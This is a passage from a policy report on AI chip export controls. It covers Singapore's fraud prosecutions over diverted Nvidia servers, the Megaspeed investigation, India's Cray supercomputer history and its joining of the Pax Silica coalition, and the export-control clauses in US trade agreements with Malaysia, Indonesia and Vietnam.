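| Three Aperia officers and three Aperia companies | Between November 2023 and February 2025, they told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers | Penal Code, section 424B |
| The controller of Luxuriate Your Life and the company | In November 2023, they told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out | Penal Code, section 424B |
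| The three Aperia officers | They received or spent the proceeds of crime | Confiscation of benefits law |
| Superphi, NJ Global Financial and an officer of both | Between May 2024 and February 2025, they acquired 917 servers that they had reason to believe were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud | Confiscation of benefits law |

If each of the 917 servers held eight chips like the H100, they would contain about 7,300 chips. That is nearly ten times the number the November 2026 rule lets a data centre use to serve Chinese companies without a licence.

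Alan Wei, one of the Aperia officers, faces 11 charges (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police allege that Wei used about S$38 million from crime to buy a house worth S$55 million (US$43 million), and they have barred its sale. Wei pleaded not guilty in July (Сизов, 2026, *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*). At that point prosecutors had not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of wrongdoing. The ministry's account of 12 November lists charges but no convictions, and the most recent defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

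### Why fraud law applied

To bring an export-control case, prosecutors would have had to show that Singapore law required a permit for the servers, and exceeding the American thresholds did not create that requirement. Some fast computers are on the multilateral control lists, so a few of the servers may have needed a permit, but none of the charges police have announced relies on the strategic goods law.

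A fraud case depends on whether the buyer lied. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get people to do something they would not otherwise have done. Charge sheets from March 2025 accused the first three men of falsely promising that the servers would not go to anyone except the authorised final recipient, according to *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, a Reuters story published by ThePrint.

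A server maker can violate US export controls by selling controlled chips that it knows are going to a forbidden buyer, so it asks its customers who will use them. A customer in Singapore who gives a false answer may commit fraud under Singapore law, even though Singapore does not enforce the US rule that led the supplier to ask. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any chip reached China or that anyone broke American law. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum of ten for breaking Malaysia's permit rule.

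The money-laundering charges extend this to companies that may never have dealt with Dell or Super Micro. But these charges rest on the allegation that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, so an acquittal on the fraud charges would presumably weaken them.

Fraud law does not cover a sale in which everyone is honest. For example, it would not have applied if a Singapore cloud company had told its supplier in 2025 that it would rent its chips to Chinese tenants, and the supplier had agreed. The November 2026 rule may narrow this gap because it requires suppliers and data centres to ask more about owners and tenants. False answers could give Singapore's police more conduct to prosecute without any change in Singapore's law.

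Prosecutions also come late. Police opened this case more than a year after the first alleged lie, and the servers had already left. A register of chips or a permit for each shipment might have caught the problem sooner. Shanmugam argued in March 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate and that enforcement was what mattered, though he did not rule out changing the laws.

If the incentives model is right, governments under pressure should find it easier to pass a rule than to apply one, but Singapore started with enforcement. It already had capable police and prosecutors, and as a trading centre it loses business if foreign suppliers can't trust what its companies tell them. Ministers have repeatedly said that no foreign government asked for the investigation. They have reason to stress this because a hedging state does not want to appear to be acting for Washington. A reporter pointed out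 to Shanmugam that members of the US House of Representatives had already named Singapore as a possible route for banned chips. Even if Washington made no request, American attention may have affected how seriously officials took the tip-off.

### Megaspeed

The police have made less progress with Megaspeed, the cloud company whose Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, drew conflicting statements in Kuala Lumpur. Megaspeed reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted any to China. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

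Megaspeed says that it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Singapore's investigation is narrower. Since February 2025, the police have been looking into whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations about server purchases. The servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

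In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

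Neither government has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. The stern warning was not a conviction, and it concerned what the former chief executive had told the police. Washington put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, which required no proof in court, only reasonable cause to believe that the company was involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The practical effect is still severe, because Washington will probably refuse the company's licence applications, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

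The American and Singaporean governments investigated Megaspeed for at least four months without coordinating. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials inspected it with the company's consent. Singapore's police interviewed the chief executive the same day and impounded her passport.

The police also wanted information about Super Micro, the American server maker, which they said had given them limited cooperation. In July 2025, they and Singapore's prosecutors asked US authorities to help them get that information. The police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. The ministry said that by November 2026 Singapore had received only "limited information or assistance".

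American officials have not publicly answered the complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department referred to its March announcement that Super Micro's co-founder and two others had been arrested. It accused them of sending about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in South-east Asia. Super Micro itself faces no charges in the United States.

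One innocent explanation, given that announcement, is that American investigators preparing to arrest people connected with Super Micro may not have wanted another government to question the company first. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, declined to speculate but said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Secrecy before the arrests would not fully explain why Singapore was still waiting eight months after them, although a continuing case could give American prosecutors other reasons to be cautious.

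The two countries' police do cooperate in related areas. In July 2026 they signed an agreement on online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering (Singapore Police Force, *Signing Of Memorandum Of Understanding*, 2026). So the difficulty probably lies in this case, or in export-control cases generally, rather than in the overall relationship.

Singapore's and Malaysia's accounts are also hard to reconcile. On 13 November Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States, Teoh reports. Singapore says it sought information from the countries where the servers went, and Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for help with the server case. Both accounts could be true if Singapore's police asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, or if the earlier request did not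 mention Megaspeed. Twenty months after Singapore first asked for help, Malaysia was only starting to check whether the chips had left.

### Who holds the records

A server maker in California might sell 100 servers to a company in Singapore and ship them to Johor, where the buyer says it will run them itself. An investigator would need records from three countries to check this.

| What an investigator needs to know | Who has the record | Who can force its disclosure |
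|---|---|---|
| What the buyer promised | The supplier in California and the buyer in Singapore | US authorities; Singapore police for the buyer's copy |
| Who paid for the servers | Banks in Singapore and elsewhere | Police in each country |
| Whether the servers are still in Johor | The data centre | Malaysian authorities |
| Who is using the chips | The data-centre operator | Authorities where the operator is based or keeps its records |

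Singapore's police can search the buyer's office, freeze its accounts and arrest its directors, which American officials can't do there. But the supplier has the serial numbers, delivery addresses and correspondence, and it may be reluctant to hand over documents that could show it should have been more suspicious. The US government can compel the supplier to produce them but may not share them with Singapore if it wants to protect its own investigation. If neither shares, the supplier continues to rely on the buyer's word, and the police can't compare what the buyer told the supplier with what happened to the servers.

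This may explain why the Aperia case reached court and the Megaspeed case has not. Aperia allegedly told suppliers that one of its own companies would be the end user, then sold 917 servers to two other Singapore companies. Invoices and bank records in Singapore could show the contradiction without help from abroad. In the Megaspeed case the declared destination was Malaysia, and the police can't tell whether the declaration was false without knowing what happened to the servers there.

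In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). If the second figure refers to Nvidia's worldwide sales, about 95 percent of the chips billed to Singapore went to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of them never enter Singapore because sellers send them straight to their final destinations. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. In such a sale, the buyer's office and its paperwork may be the only things in Singapore.

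Shanmugam described the trade as a chain in which every country has to enforce its own laws. Singapore's complaint shows that enforcement in one country can fail without evidence from the others. Malaysia's request for the names of chip importers, made three weeks later, concerned the same lack of evidence in a country that receives the chips.

The new licence requirement could help close it, because licence applications will give American officials a record of most large sales to local companies in Singapore. They could send Singapore the buyers' names and the quantities, and Singapore could report back on whether the chips are there and who is renting them. Neither government has announced such an exchange. Without one, BIS will know more about what buyers promise but will still depend on occasional visits to check.

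### Listed despite joining

Singapore first responded to the November rule by asking for practical arrangements and avoiding a public dispute. Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to follow up on ways for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to American technology. Wong said the same day that Singapore could manage the effect on goods that only pass through its books, but he was more concerned about chips that local companies and data centres use. He also offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore, as the government had done at Megaspeed in 2025.

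On 24 November Wong repeated that it was not Singapore's role to enforce other countries' controls. But according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), he also said Singapore would ensure that businesses there complied with them. If that paraphrase is exact, he went further than the Ministry of Home Affairs, which had said only that it expected companies to take foreign controls into account. Ensuring compliance would require officials to monitor companies that have not lied. Singapore has not announced a law or inspection programme for this, so its policy has probably not changed.

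The United States combined the listing with praise. The Commerce Department said the five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said Washington wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports a briefing in which he said he was very impressed with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access.

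Helberg's promise applies to entities, meaning companies and other organisations, so it offers access to buyers that pass American checks, whether or not their government has joined the coalition. A trustworthy company in Malaysia could claim the same treatment. Helberg also left questions about investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments. The State Department leads Pax Silica, but BIS, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. Any goodwill Singapore earned by joining is therefore mostly with a department that does not decide who gets chips.

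The two statements are compatible if the listing reflects the kind of trade that passes through Singapore. A country that accounts for 22 percent of Nvidia's sales and uses very few of the chips carries a high risk of diversion even if its government does everything Washington asks. In that case, prosecutions and membership would not be enough to get Singapore off the list. The government would also have to change how companies book sales there or show where the chips go. BIS has not explained how it assessed the risk, so Singapore can't be sure which of these steps would help.

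Membership may still have made it easier to reach American officials. Teo discussed Megaspeed with the deputy secretary of state days before the rule came out and met Kessler soon after, while Malaysia's trade ministry was still waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially. But Teo was already in the United States on a planned visit, and Singapore had close ties with Washington long before Pax Silica. The State Department also wants Singapore's help when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Any of these could have led to the same meetings.

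Licensing decisions over the next year will provide a better test. If BIS approves Singaporean applications faster than similar ones from Malaysia and Thailand, Singapore will have gained something from its relationship with Washington, though either its membership or its record of prosecutions could explain the difference. Early signs were not encouraging. AsiaOne reports that on 27 November, ten days after the meeting with Kessler, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said at a conference that Singapore had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers there.

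## India's bargaining and its entry into Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica two months after Singapore but, unlike Singapore, is not on the November 2026 licensing list. It gave up very little to join. Washington's terms were harder in the 1980s, when India negotiated for years to buy one American supercomputer, accepted a weaker model than it wanted, and soon began building its own.

### The Cray supercomputer

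India wanted the computer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Weaker machines needed more than 150 hours, so most of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

The same machine could help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had set off a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union, which American officials feared would get hold of the technology. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement. Washington had reportedly dropped both demands, but the details remained secret.

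India had also shown interest in a Japanese supercomputer. But in November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, which presumably made it harder for India to play one supplier off against the other.

The final agreement came in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. India had asked for Cray Research's two-processor XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A second agreement set guidelines for future computer exports. An Indian minister told parliament that the larger model was "not considered releasable", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). He added that the smaller model used identical processors and met India's needs, and that the two governments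 would consult regularly so that later sales kept up with new technology.

India's weather forecasting centre dedicated the machine in March 1989. It remained under direct American security until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. The Times of India reported in 1992 that engineers had tried to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles, but that American restrictions had kept them out. Cray cited this report as evidence that the safeguards worked.

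A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reported that the computer was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory the following March. Its technology was 11 years old by then, and Cray could not find another buyer.

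### India builds its own

India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a computer capable of more than a billion calculations per second. C-DAC delivered the first such computer, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work, according to its *Supercomputing in India*.

A Cray relied on a few very fast, specially built processors. C-DAC instead linked as many as 256 small computers that it could readily buy. Each handled part of a problem and exchanged results with the others. This approach, called parallel processing, works well only on problems that programmers can divide up, but it is much cheaper. A PARAM cost about $350,000, while a basic Cray cost $10 million. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore, although far less powerful than Cray's best machines.

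C-DAC's history presents the programme as a response to an American refusal to sell India a supercomputer. It omits the XMP-14, which the United States had agreed to sell the year before C-DAC was founded. The failed Bangalore sale can't have been the cause, because the first PARAM was running more than a year before India withdrew from it. American policy could have prompted the programme only through the refusal to sell the larger model and the long dispute over who would control the machine.

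That influence was probably real. The safeguards meant that India could not count on an American supercomputer for defence work, whatever it paid. Auerbach also reports that the Indian government funded the project because it was tired of fighting over licences. But much of the evidence comes from organisations that stood to benefit from this account. C-DAC had reason to present itself as a national answer to foreign pressure, and Cray wanted Washington to loosen its controls. India might also have funded parallel computing without any dispute, as several other governments did in the 1980s.

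The domestic machines made it easier for India to walk away from the Bangalore deal. A Cray representative complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. But Gary Milhollin, who ran an American research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought India's need to develop its own supercomputer showed that the policy had worked. They were judging the policy by different aims, since export controls can slow a weapons programme even if American companies lose a customer.

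PARAM competed well at the cheaper end of the market. It had 14 buyers by 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. India Environment Portal later put total sales at 30, with only four abroad. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier list of foreign buyers, but exports were small on either count.

C-DAC also competed with Cray to replace the weather centre's computer nearly a decade after it was installed. Business Standard describes the old computer as an XMP-216, which had two processors and more memory than the XMP-24. If that is right, Washington eventually allowed India a more capable computer than the one it had refused in 1987.

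India went back to American machines for its fastest supercomputers. Feldman (2018) reported that in January 2018 the top two were both Crays, one of them at the same weather centre. C-DAC also still relied on American suppliers. According to Computerworld, its later PARAMs used processors from Sun Microsystems and IBM, and it designed its own communications chip but had it made abroad.

The programme gave India skills and some bargaining power, but not independence. It would be harder to repeat with AI chips because the current controls apply to the processors themselves. In the 1980s Washington mainly restricted complete supercomputers, so C-DAC could buy ordinary processors and connect them.

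### Objections to the 2025 quota

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed India in the middle tier, with a default quota of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip). Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, thought the rule brought back the old licensing regime, according to DQIndia's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*. He compared it to earlier controls on space and atomic technology, which he said Indian engineers had overcome by creating their own technology.

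The government was more guarded. Unnamed officials said only that ministries were evaluating the impact, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). Ashok Chandak, the head of India's electronics and semiconductor association, expected little effect in the short term but worried that companies could not be sure of getting licences for large projects.

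The quota was well above what the government itself planned to use. Its AI programme aimed to make 10,000 GPUs available, and by March 2025 companies had offered 14,517. Even if all of them had been as powerful as the H100, they would have used 29 percent of the quota:

14,517 × 15,800 ÷ 790,000,000 ≈ 0.29

The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* similarly noted that the 2027 allowance for a single operator with advance American approval was three times the size of what was then the largest public AI cluster.

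Private demand made the limit a more serious problem. In April 2025 Carnegie India brought together officials from both countries, company representatives and lawyers. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that an executive from an American chip company expected India to pass the limit soon. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the limit would have allowed only about 17,000 of them. The 7 percent limit on American cloud companies was also a problem for those already running large operations in India.

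Participants at the Carnegie meeting recommended that Washington simplify its requirements and set each country's quota by its population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States. Counting population would have given India a larger quota without any change in Indian policy. The Diffusion Rule instead offered more chips to governments that gave security assurances. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, interprets this to mean that middle-tier countries would have to coordinate with American export policy to get more computing power. The meeting's participants nonetheless accepted the rule's purpose of stopping smuggling and keeping rivals from training AI models abroad.

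Some Indians doubted that the country should worry so much about AI hardware. A columnist in Business Standard pointed out that India had built software exports of $163 billion a year with almost no role in developing the hardware, and thought the country should focus on growth rather than pride.

It is unclear how hard the Indian government pressed Washington to change the rule. In March 2025 members of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the effect of American restrictions. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied in *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025) by describing India's AI programme. In July another member asked whether India had sought a better classification or an exemption. In *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), the ministry noted that Washington had issued the rule in January and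 cancelled it in May, but did not say whether India had sought either. India may have lobbied privately, but the Trump administration dropped the quotas for every middle-tier country, so India's relief did not depend on a concession of its own.

### What India signed

Relations then worsened for other reasons. Washington imposed a 25 percent "reciprocal" tariff on Indian goods and a further 25 percent to penalise India for buying Russian oil. President Trump's involvement in the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 revived Indian suspicions that Washington favoured Pakistan. When Pax Silica began in December, India neither signed nor took part, and some commentators worried that India had missed a chance to help shape chip supply chains. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would receive an invitation. Bhandari writes that even then few expected India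 to join so quickly.

India reached a trade deal with the United States before it joined Pax Silica. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), published on 7 February, sets out a framework that would lower the reciprocal tariff to 18 percent. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including energy, aircraft and technology. Both governments said they would significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. They also agreed to cooperate on export controls and reviews of foreign investment, but did not say what that would involve.

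On 20 February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration and a bilateral addendum to it. Under the Declaration, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but it does not specify a number of chips or how to decide who counts as trusted. In the text published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), members also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own rules. The Declaration does not require India to adopt American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

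The addendum is equally loose about chips. In its full text, carried in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), the two countries say they intend to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI" and encourage investment in data centres. They also pledge to adopt regulation that favours innovation. Several countries signed a statement with the same title as the addendum and some of the same wording, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

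The table compares these terms with the two earlier sets of American conditions.

| Issue | Cray sale of 1987 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | February 2026 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing power | A one-processor model instead of two | About 50,000 H100s by default | No limit and no guaranteed supply |
| Users | Defence engineers reportedly kept out | Applicants for national approval list their customers | No terms |
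| Monitoring | American security until 1994 | Approved operators report chip counts and accept audits | No terms |
| Indian government's part | Safeguards agreement, details secret | Security assurances in return for a larger quota | Unspecified cooperation on export controls |

Although the commitments are blank, Indian companies' data centres still face the November 2026 rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies. Washington could impose that limit without India's consent.

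### A seat at the table, or less autonomy

Supporters in India emphasised influence as well as chips. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, told Arab News that membership gave India a "seat at the table" on AI and better access to chips and minerals that it lacks. Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution told the same outlet that membership could give Indian companies preferential access to computing power, models and markets. He argued that India would profit from AI anyway, but that as a member it would also have influence (*India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*, 2026).

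The foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan made a stronger claim in *India and the United States* (2026). He called the agreements a turning point that would help with India's shortage of computing power, and argued that Trump was in effect upgrading India from its middle-tier status. But the quotas had ended nine months earlier, which had also benefited countries outside Pax Silica. An upgrade would have to give India something that Malaysia or Brazil did not have in February 2026, and the agreements contain no such promise.

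Bhandari was more cautious and wanted assurances that Washington would not arbitrarily withdraw its technology once India had adopted it. He also expected India to make its own decisions about Chinese suppliers, as it had with Huawei in its telecoms networks. Indian companies might prefer cheap Chinese data-centre hardware regardless of what their government had signed.

In parliament, the dispute over autonomy focused on the trade deal. Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, asked how the government could keep its promises on digital trade and still control its own rules. The junior technology minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that India had preserved its regulatory autonomy over data, according to Daily Excelsior's *India-US interim pact in no way restricts India’s regulatory autonomy*.

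Gandhi's concern has some basis in the texts. India committed to address "burdensome practices" that hinder digital trade, and in the Pax Silica addendum it pledged to favour innovation-friendly regulation. American officials could cite both commitments if India later proposed strict rules for AI companies or data storage. The commitments are vague, but they bear more directly on Indian domestic law than anything India accepted on chips.

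### Chip supply after joining

There is little sign that membership has changed India's chip supply. In April 2026 India's foreign secretary met Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, and they agreed to advance cooperation on AI and minerals. Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica, focus on AI* (2026) mentions no chip deliveries or new purchasing arrangement.

By July, buying chips may have become slower. Nvidia had reportedly drawn up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia to stop its products from reaching China through other countries. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) cites analysts who said Indian buyers might have to provide more documents about their ownership, customers and contracts. They expected small cloud companies and start-ups to suffer most, because a delay of even a few weeks can upset their plans. Government-backed purchases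 would be easier to document.

The same analysts did not expect India to lose access. One said Nvidia saw the country as a growth market rather than an export-control risk, and planned installations would probably go ahead. Nvidia's interest in Indian customers predates Pax Silica. The reported crackdown centred on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Two of these had joined the coalition at its launch, so membership evidently did not protect buyers from closer checks.

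Membership also did not keep Singapore off the November list. BIS has not said why it left India out, but a lower risk of diversion is one possible reason. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) quotes an American expert who said the four listed countries in South-east Asia had served as transshipment networks. India buys chips mainly for domestic use, so this explanation is plausible, although it does not account for Brazil.

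India also benefits from its treatment under older export rules. The November rule restored licensing for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster notes. India has been outside all three since 2011, so BIS would have had to add it by name to require licences. Pax Silica may have made that less likely, but India would probably have stayed off the list without it.

### Why India joined

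Many Indians regard chips as a pressing need. The Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* reports that Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house, told parliament that computing power, especially GPUs, was the biggest constraint on India's AI ambitions, ahead of money and talent. The trade statement and the addendum both mention access to processors, and this very likely played some part in India's decision.

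In February 2026 Indian companies could already buy AI chips without an American licence, and they would have kept that freedom if India had stayed out of Pax Silica. Signing could at most protect India against a future change in the rules, and that protection had some value after the Diffusion Rule.

India had little to lose by joining Pax Silica, so even a small gain could justify it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to American chips is worth 100 to India and that signing raises its chance of keeping that access from 0.80 to 0.85. The expected gain is 5. If India loses only 3 through reduced Chinese goodwill and trouble at home, it should sign. It should refuse if Washington also demands customer screening and a ban on Chinese tenants that together would set it back 20. India's accession is therefore weak evidence about whether chips would persuade it to accept real restrictions.

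Trade and wider relations between India and the United States explain the timing better. The penalty tariff over Russian oil ended on 7 February, thirteen days before the signing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). At the ceremony, Gor presented Pax Silica as the next step after the trade deal, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described India's entry as a sign that the two countries were repairing ties after a turbulent year.

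When India joined Pax Silica, it was still waiting for part of its reward, a cut in the reciprocal tariff from 25 to 18 percent. Gor said that day that the cut would come "very soon". Hours later the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, The Wire reported, and Trump announced a 10 percent levy on all countries. India stayed in Pax Silica, and in November it signed the more demanding San Francisco Declaration. Tariff relief may have prompted India to join, but it doesn't easily explain why India went further nine months later.

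India's size gave Washington a reason to want it in the coalition. Kotasthane estimates that India has around a fifth of the world's chip designers, and Google plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub there. But size does not explain when India joined. The coalition began without India in December 2025, and the main change over the next two months was in relations between the two governments. Size is also not needed to explain India's light terms, since much smaller members such as Qatar and Greece joined without a duty to screen customers. Size may matter more if Washington ever asks members for binding controls, because India could refuse at less risk than Singapore.

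## Export-control clauses in trade deals with Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia

India's trade statement of February 2026 promised cooperation on export controls without defining it. Malaysia and Indonesia signed far more specific agreements. Each agreed to align with American export controls, and in return the United States agreed to limit a tariff. Vietnam is still negotiating a deal and also wants to leave a restricted group in the American export-control system. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind these bargains, so the three cases are a partial test of what happens to export-control promises when the reward for them weakens.

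### Malaysia's promise to align

Malaysia negotiated over chips and tariffs together. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then its trade minister, described AI chip controls as part of the economic and national security section of the trade talks, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. The article mentions the July 2025 permit rule in the same context, which is fairly direct evidence that the rule was part of the tariff negotiations.

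President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (main text, American Presidency Project, 2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also stop its companies from undermining those controls or "backfilling", which means supplying what American firms may not. It has a weaker duty regarding companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Malaysia must cooperate, within its own laws, "with a view to restricting" business with them.

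Under an annex published in the White House's *Tariff Schedule of Malaysia* (2025), Malaysia must block unauthorised exports, re-exports and domestic transfers of any item under US export controls, unless the exporter presents an authorisation from BIS or shows that it needs none. Malaysia must also screen its customs and transaction data on these goods, share the data with American authorities, and strengthen its penalties and investigations.

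The permit rule already required exporters of AI chips to have a foreign re-export licence, but it covered only chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. If a company in Penang sells H100 servers to one in Johor, neither has to tell the trade ministry, MITI, under that rule. The annex would require Malaysia to stop the sale unless the seller had American permission or could show that it needed none.

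It is unclear whether "in force" covers only the American controls that existed when Malaysia signed in October 2025 or later ones too. At that time, American law generally let data centres rent chips to Chinese customers. If the phrase includes later controls, the November 2026 limit on those rentals would have become part of Malaysia's obligations without any new negotiation. Otherwise, Malaysia could have left those rentals unrestricted.

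MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes the clause as mere cooperation, with any implementation subject to Malaysian law. The agreement's text partly supports this reading, because Malaysia is to align "through its domestic regulatory process". But those words more naturally describe how Malaysia should align than whether it has to. The agreement sets up no tribunal to settle the matter. A government that thinks the other has broken a promise can act under its own law, which for Washington would mostly mean raising tariffs.

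In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some goods. It promised much less on chips. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" consider this when administering export controls. Yet under the annexes, Malaysian multinationals are expected to buy $43.5 billion of data-centre equipment, including GPU servers, between 2025 and 2029. The agreement did not promise these companies licences, which they have needed since November 2026 for the advanced chips in those purchases.

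### Indonesia's agreement and Vietnam's framework

Indonesia signed its agreement on 19 February 2026, the day before the court's ruling. According to the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), the main clause requires Indonesia to "align with U.S. export controls" and omits the words "all unilateral" and "in force". The difference may be small in practice, since US limits on AI chips are US export controls under either wording.

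Indonesia did win other changes. Energy Connects' *Trump, Prabowo Finish Trade Deal Slashing Tariff Rate to 19%* reports that Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's senior economic minister, said Washington had agreed to drop articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea, and defence and border security because they did not concern economic cooperation. The export-control clause stayed in, evidently because Washington either regarded it as economic or was unwilling to give it up.

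The annex requires more of Indonesia than of Malaysia, which has had a strategic trade law since 2010. In the World Trade Institute text, Indonesia must adopt a "robust" system for controlling strategic goods, as a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction already requires. It must also establish civil and criminal penalties, share export-control data, and cooperate on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Indonesia must set up security reviews of foreign investment, while Malaysia only has to explore them.

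Both annexes require each government to use communications suppliers that do not compromise security. *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026), an opinion article in the Jakarta Post, argued that such clauses could outlast the tariff terms and change which suppliers Indonesia chooses. The clauses name 5G, 6G, satellites and undersea cables but not AI chips. A government could therefore follow them on mobile networks and still argue that its data centres are free to buy Huawei's processors.

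Vietnam has made no comparable commitment. Its October 2025 framework mentions cooperation on export controls, but it is a plan for an agreement and does not require Vietnam to align with US controls.

| Issue | Malaysia | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Agreement, October 2025 | Agreement, February 2026 | Framework, October 2025 |
| Duty on US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with US export controls | Cooperate |
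| Domestic enforcement | Strengthen an existing system | Build a system with penalties | No detailed terms |
| Data for US authorities | Customs and transaction data | Export-control data | No detailed terms |
| Reciprocal tariff offered | At most 19 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| US promise on export controls | May consider cooperation | May consider cooperation | Separate promise to change Vietnam's status |
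| Legal position | Never ratified | Signed; entry into force unclear | Final deal still under negotiation in November 2026 |

### What the Supreme Court ruling changed

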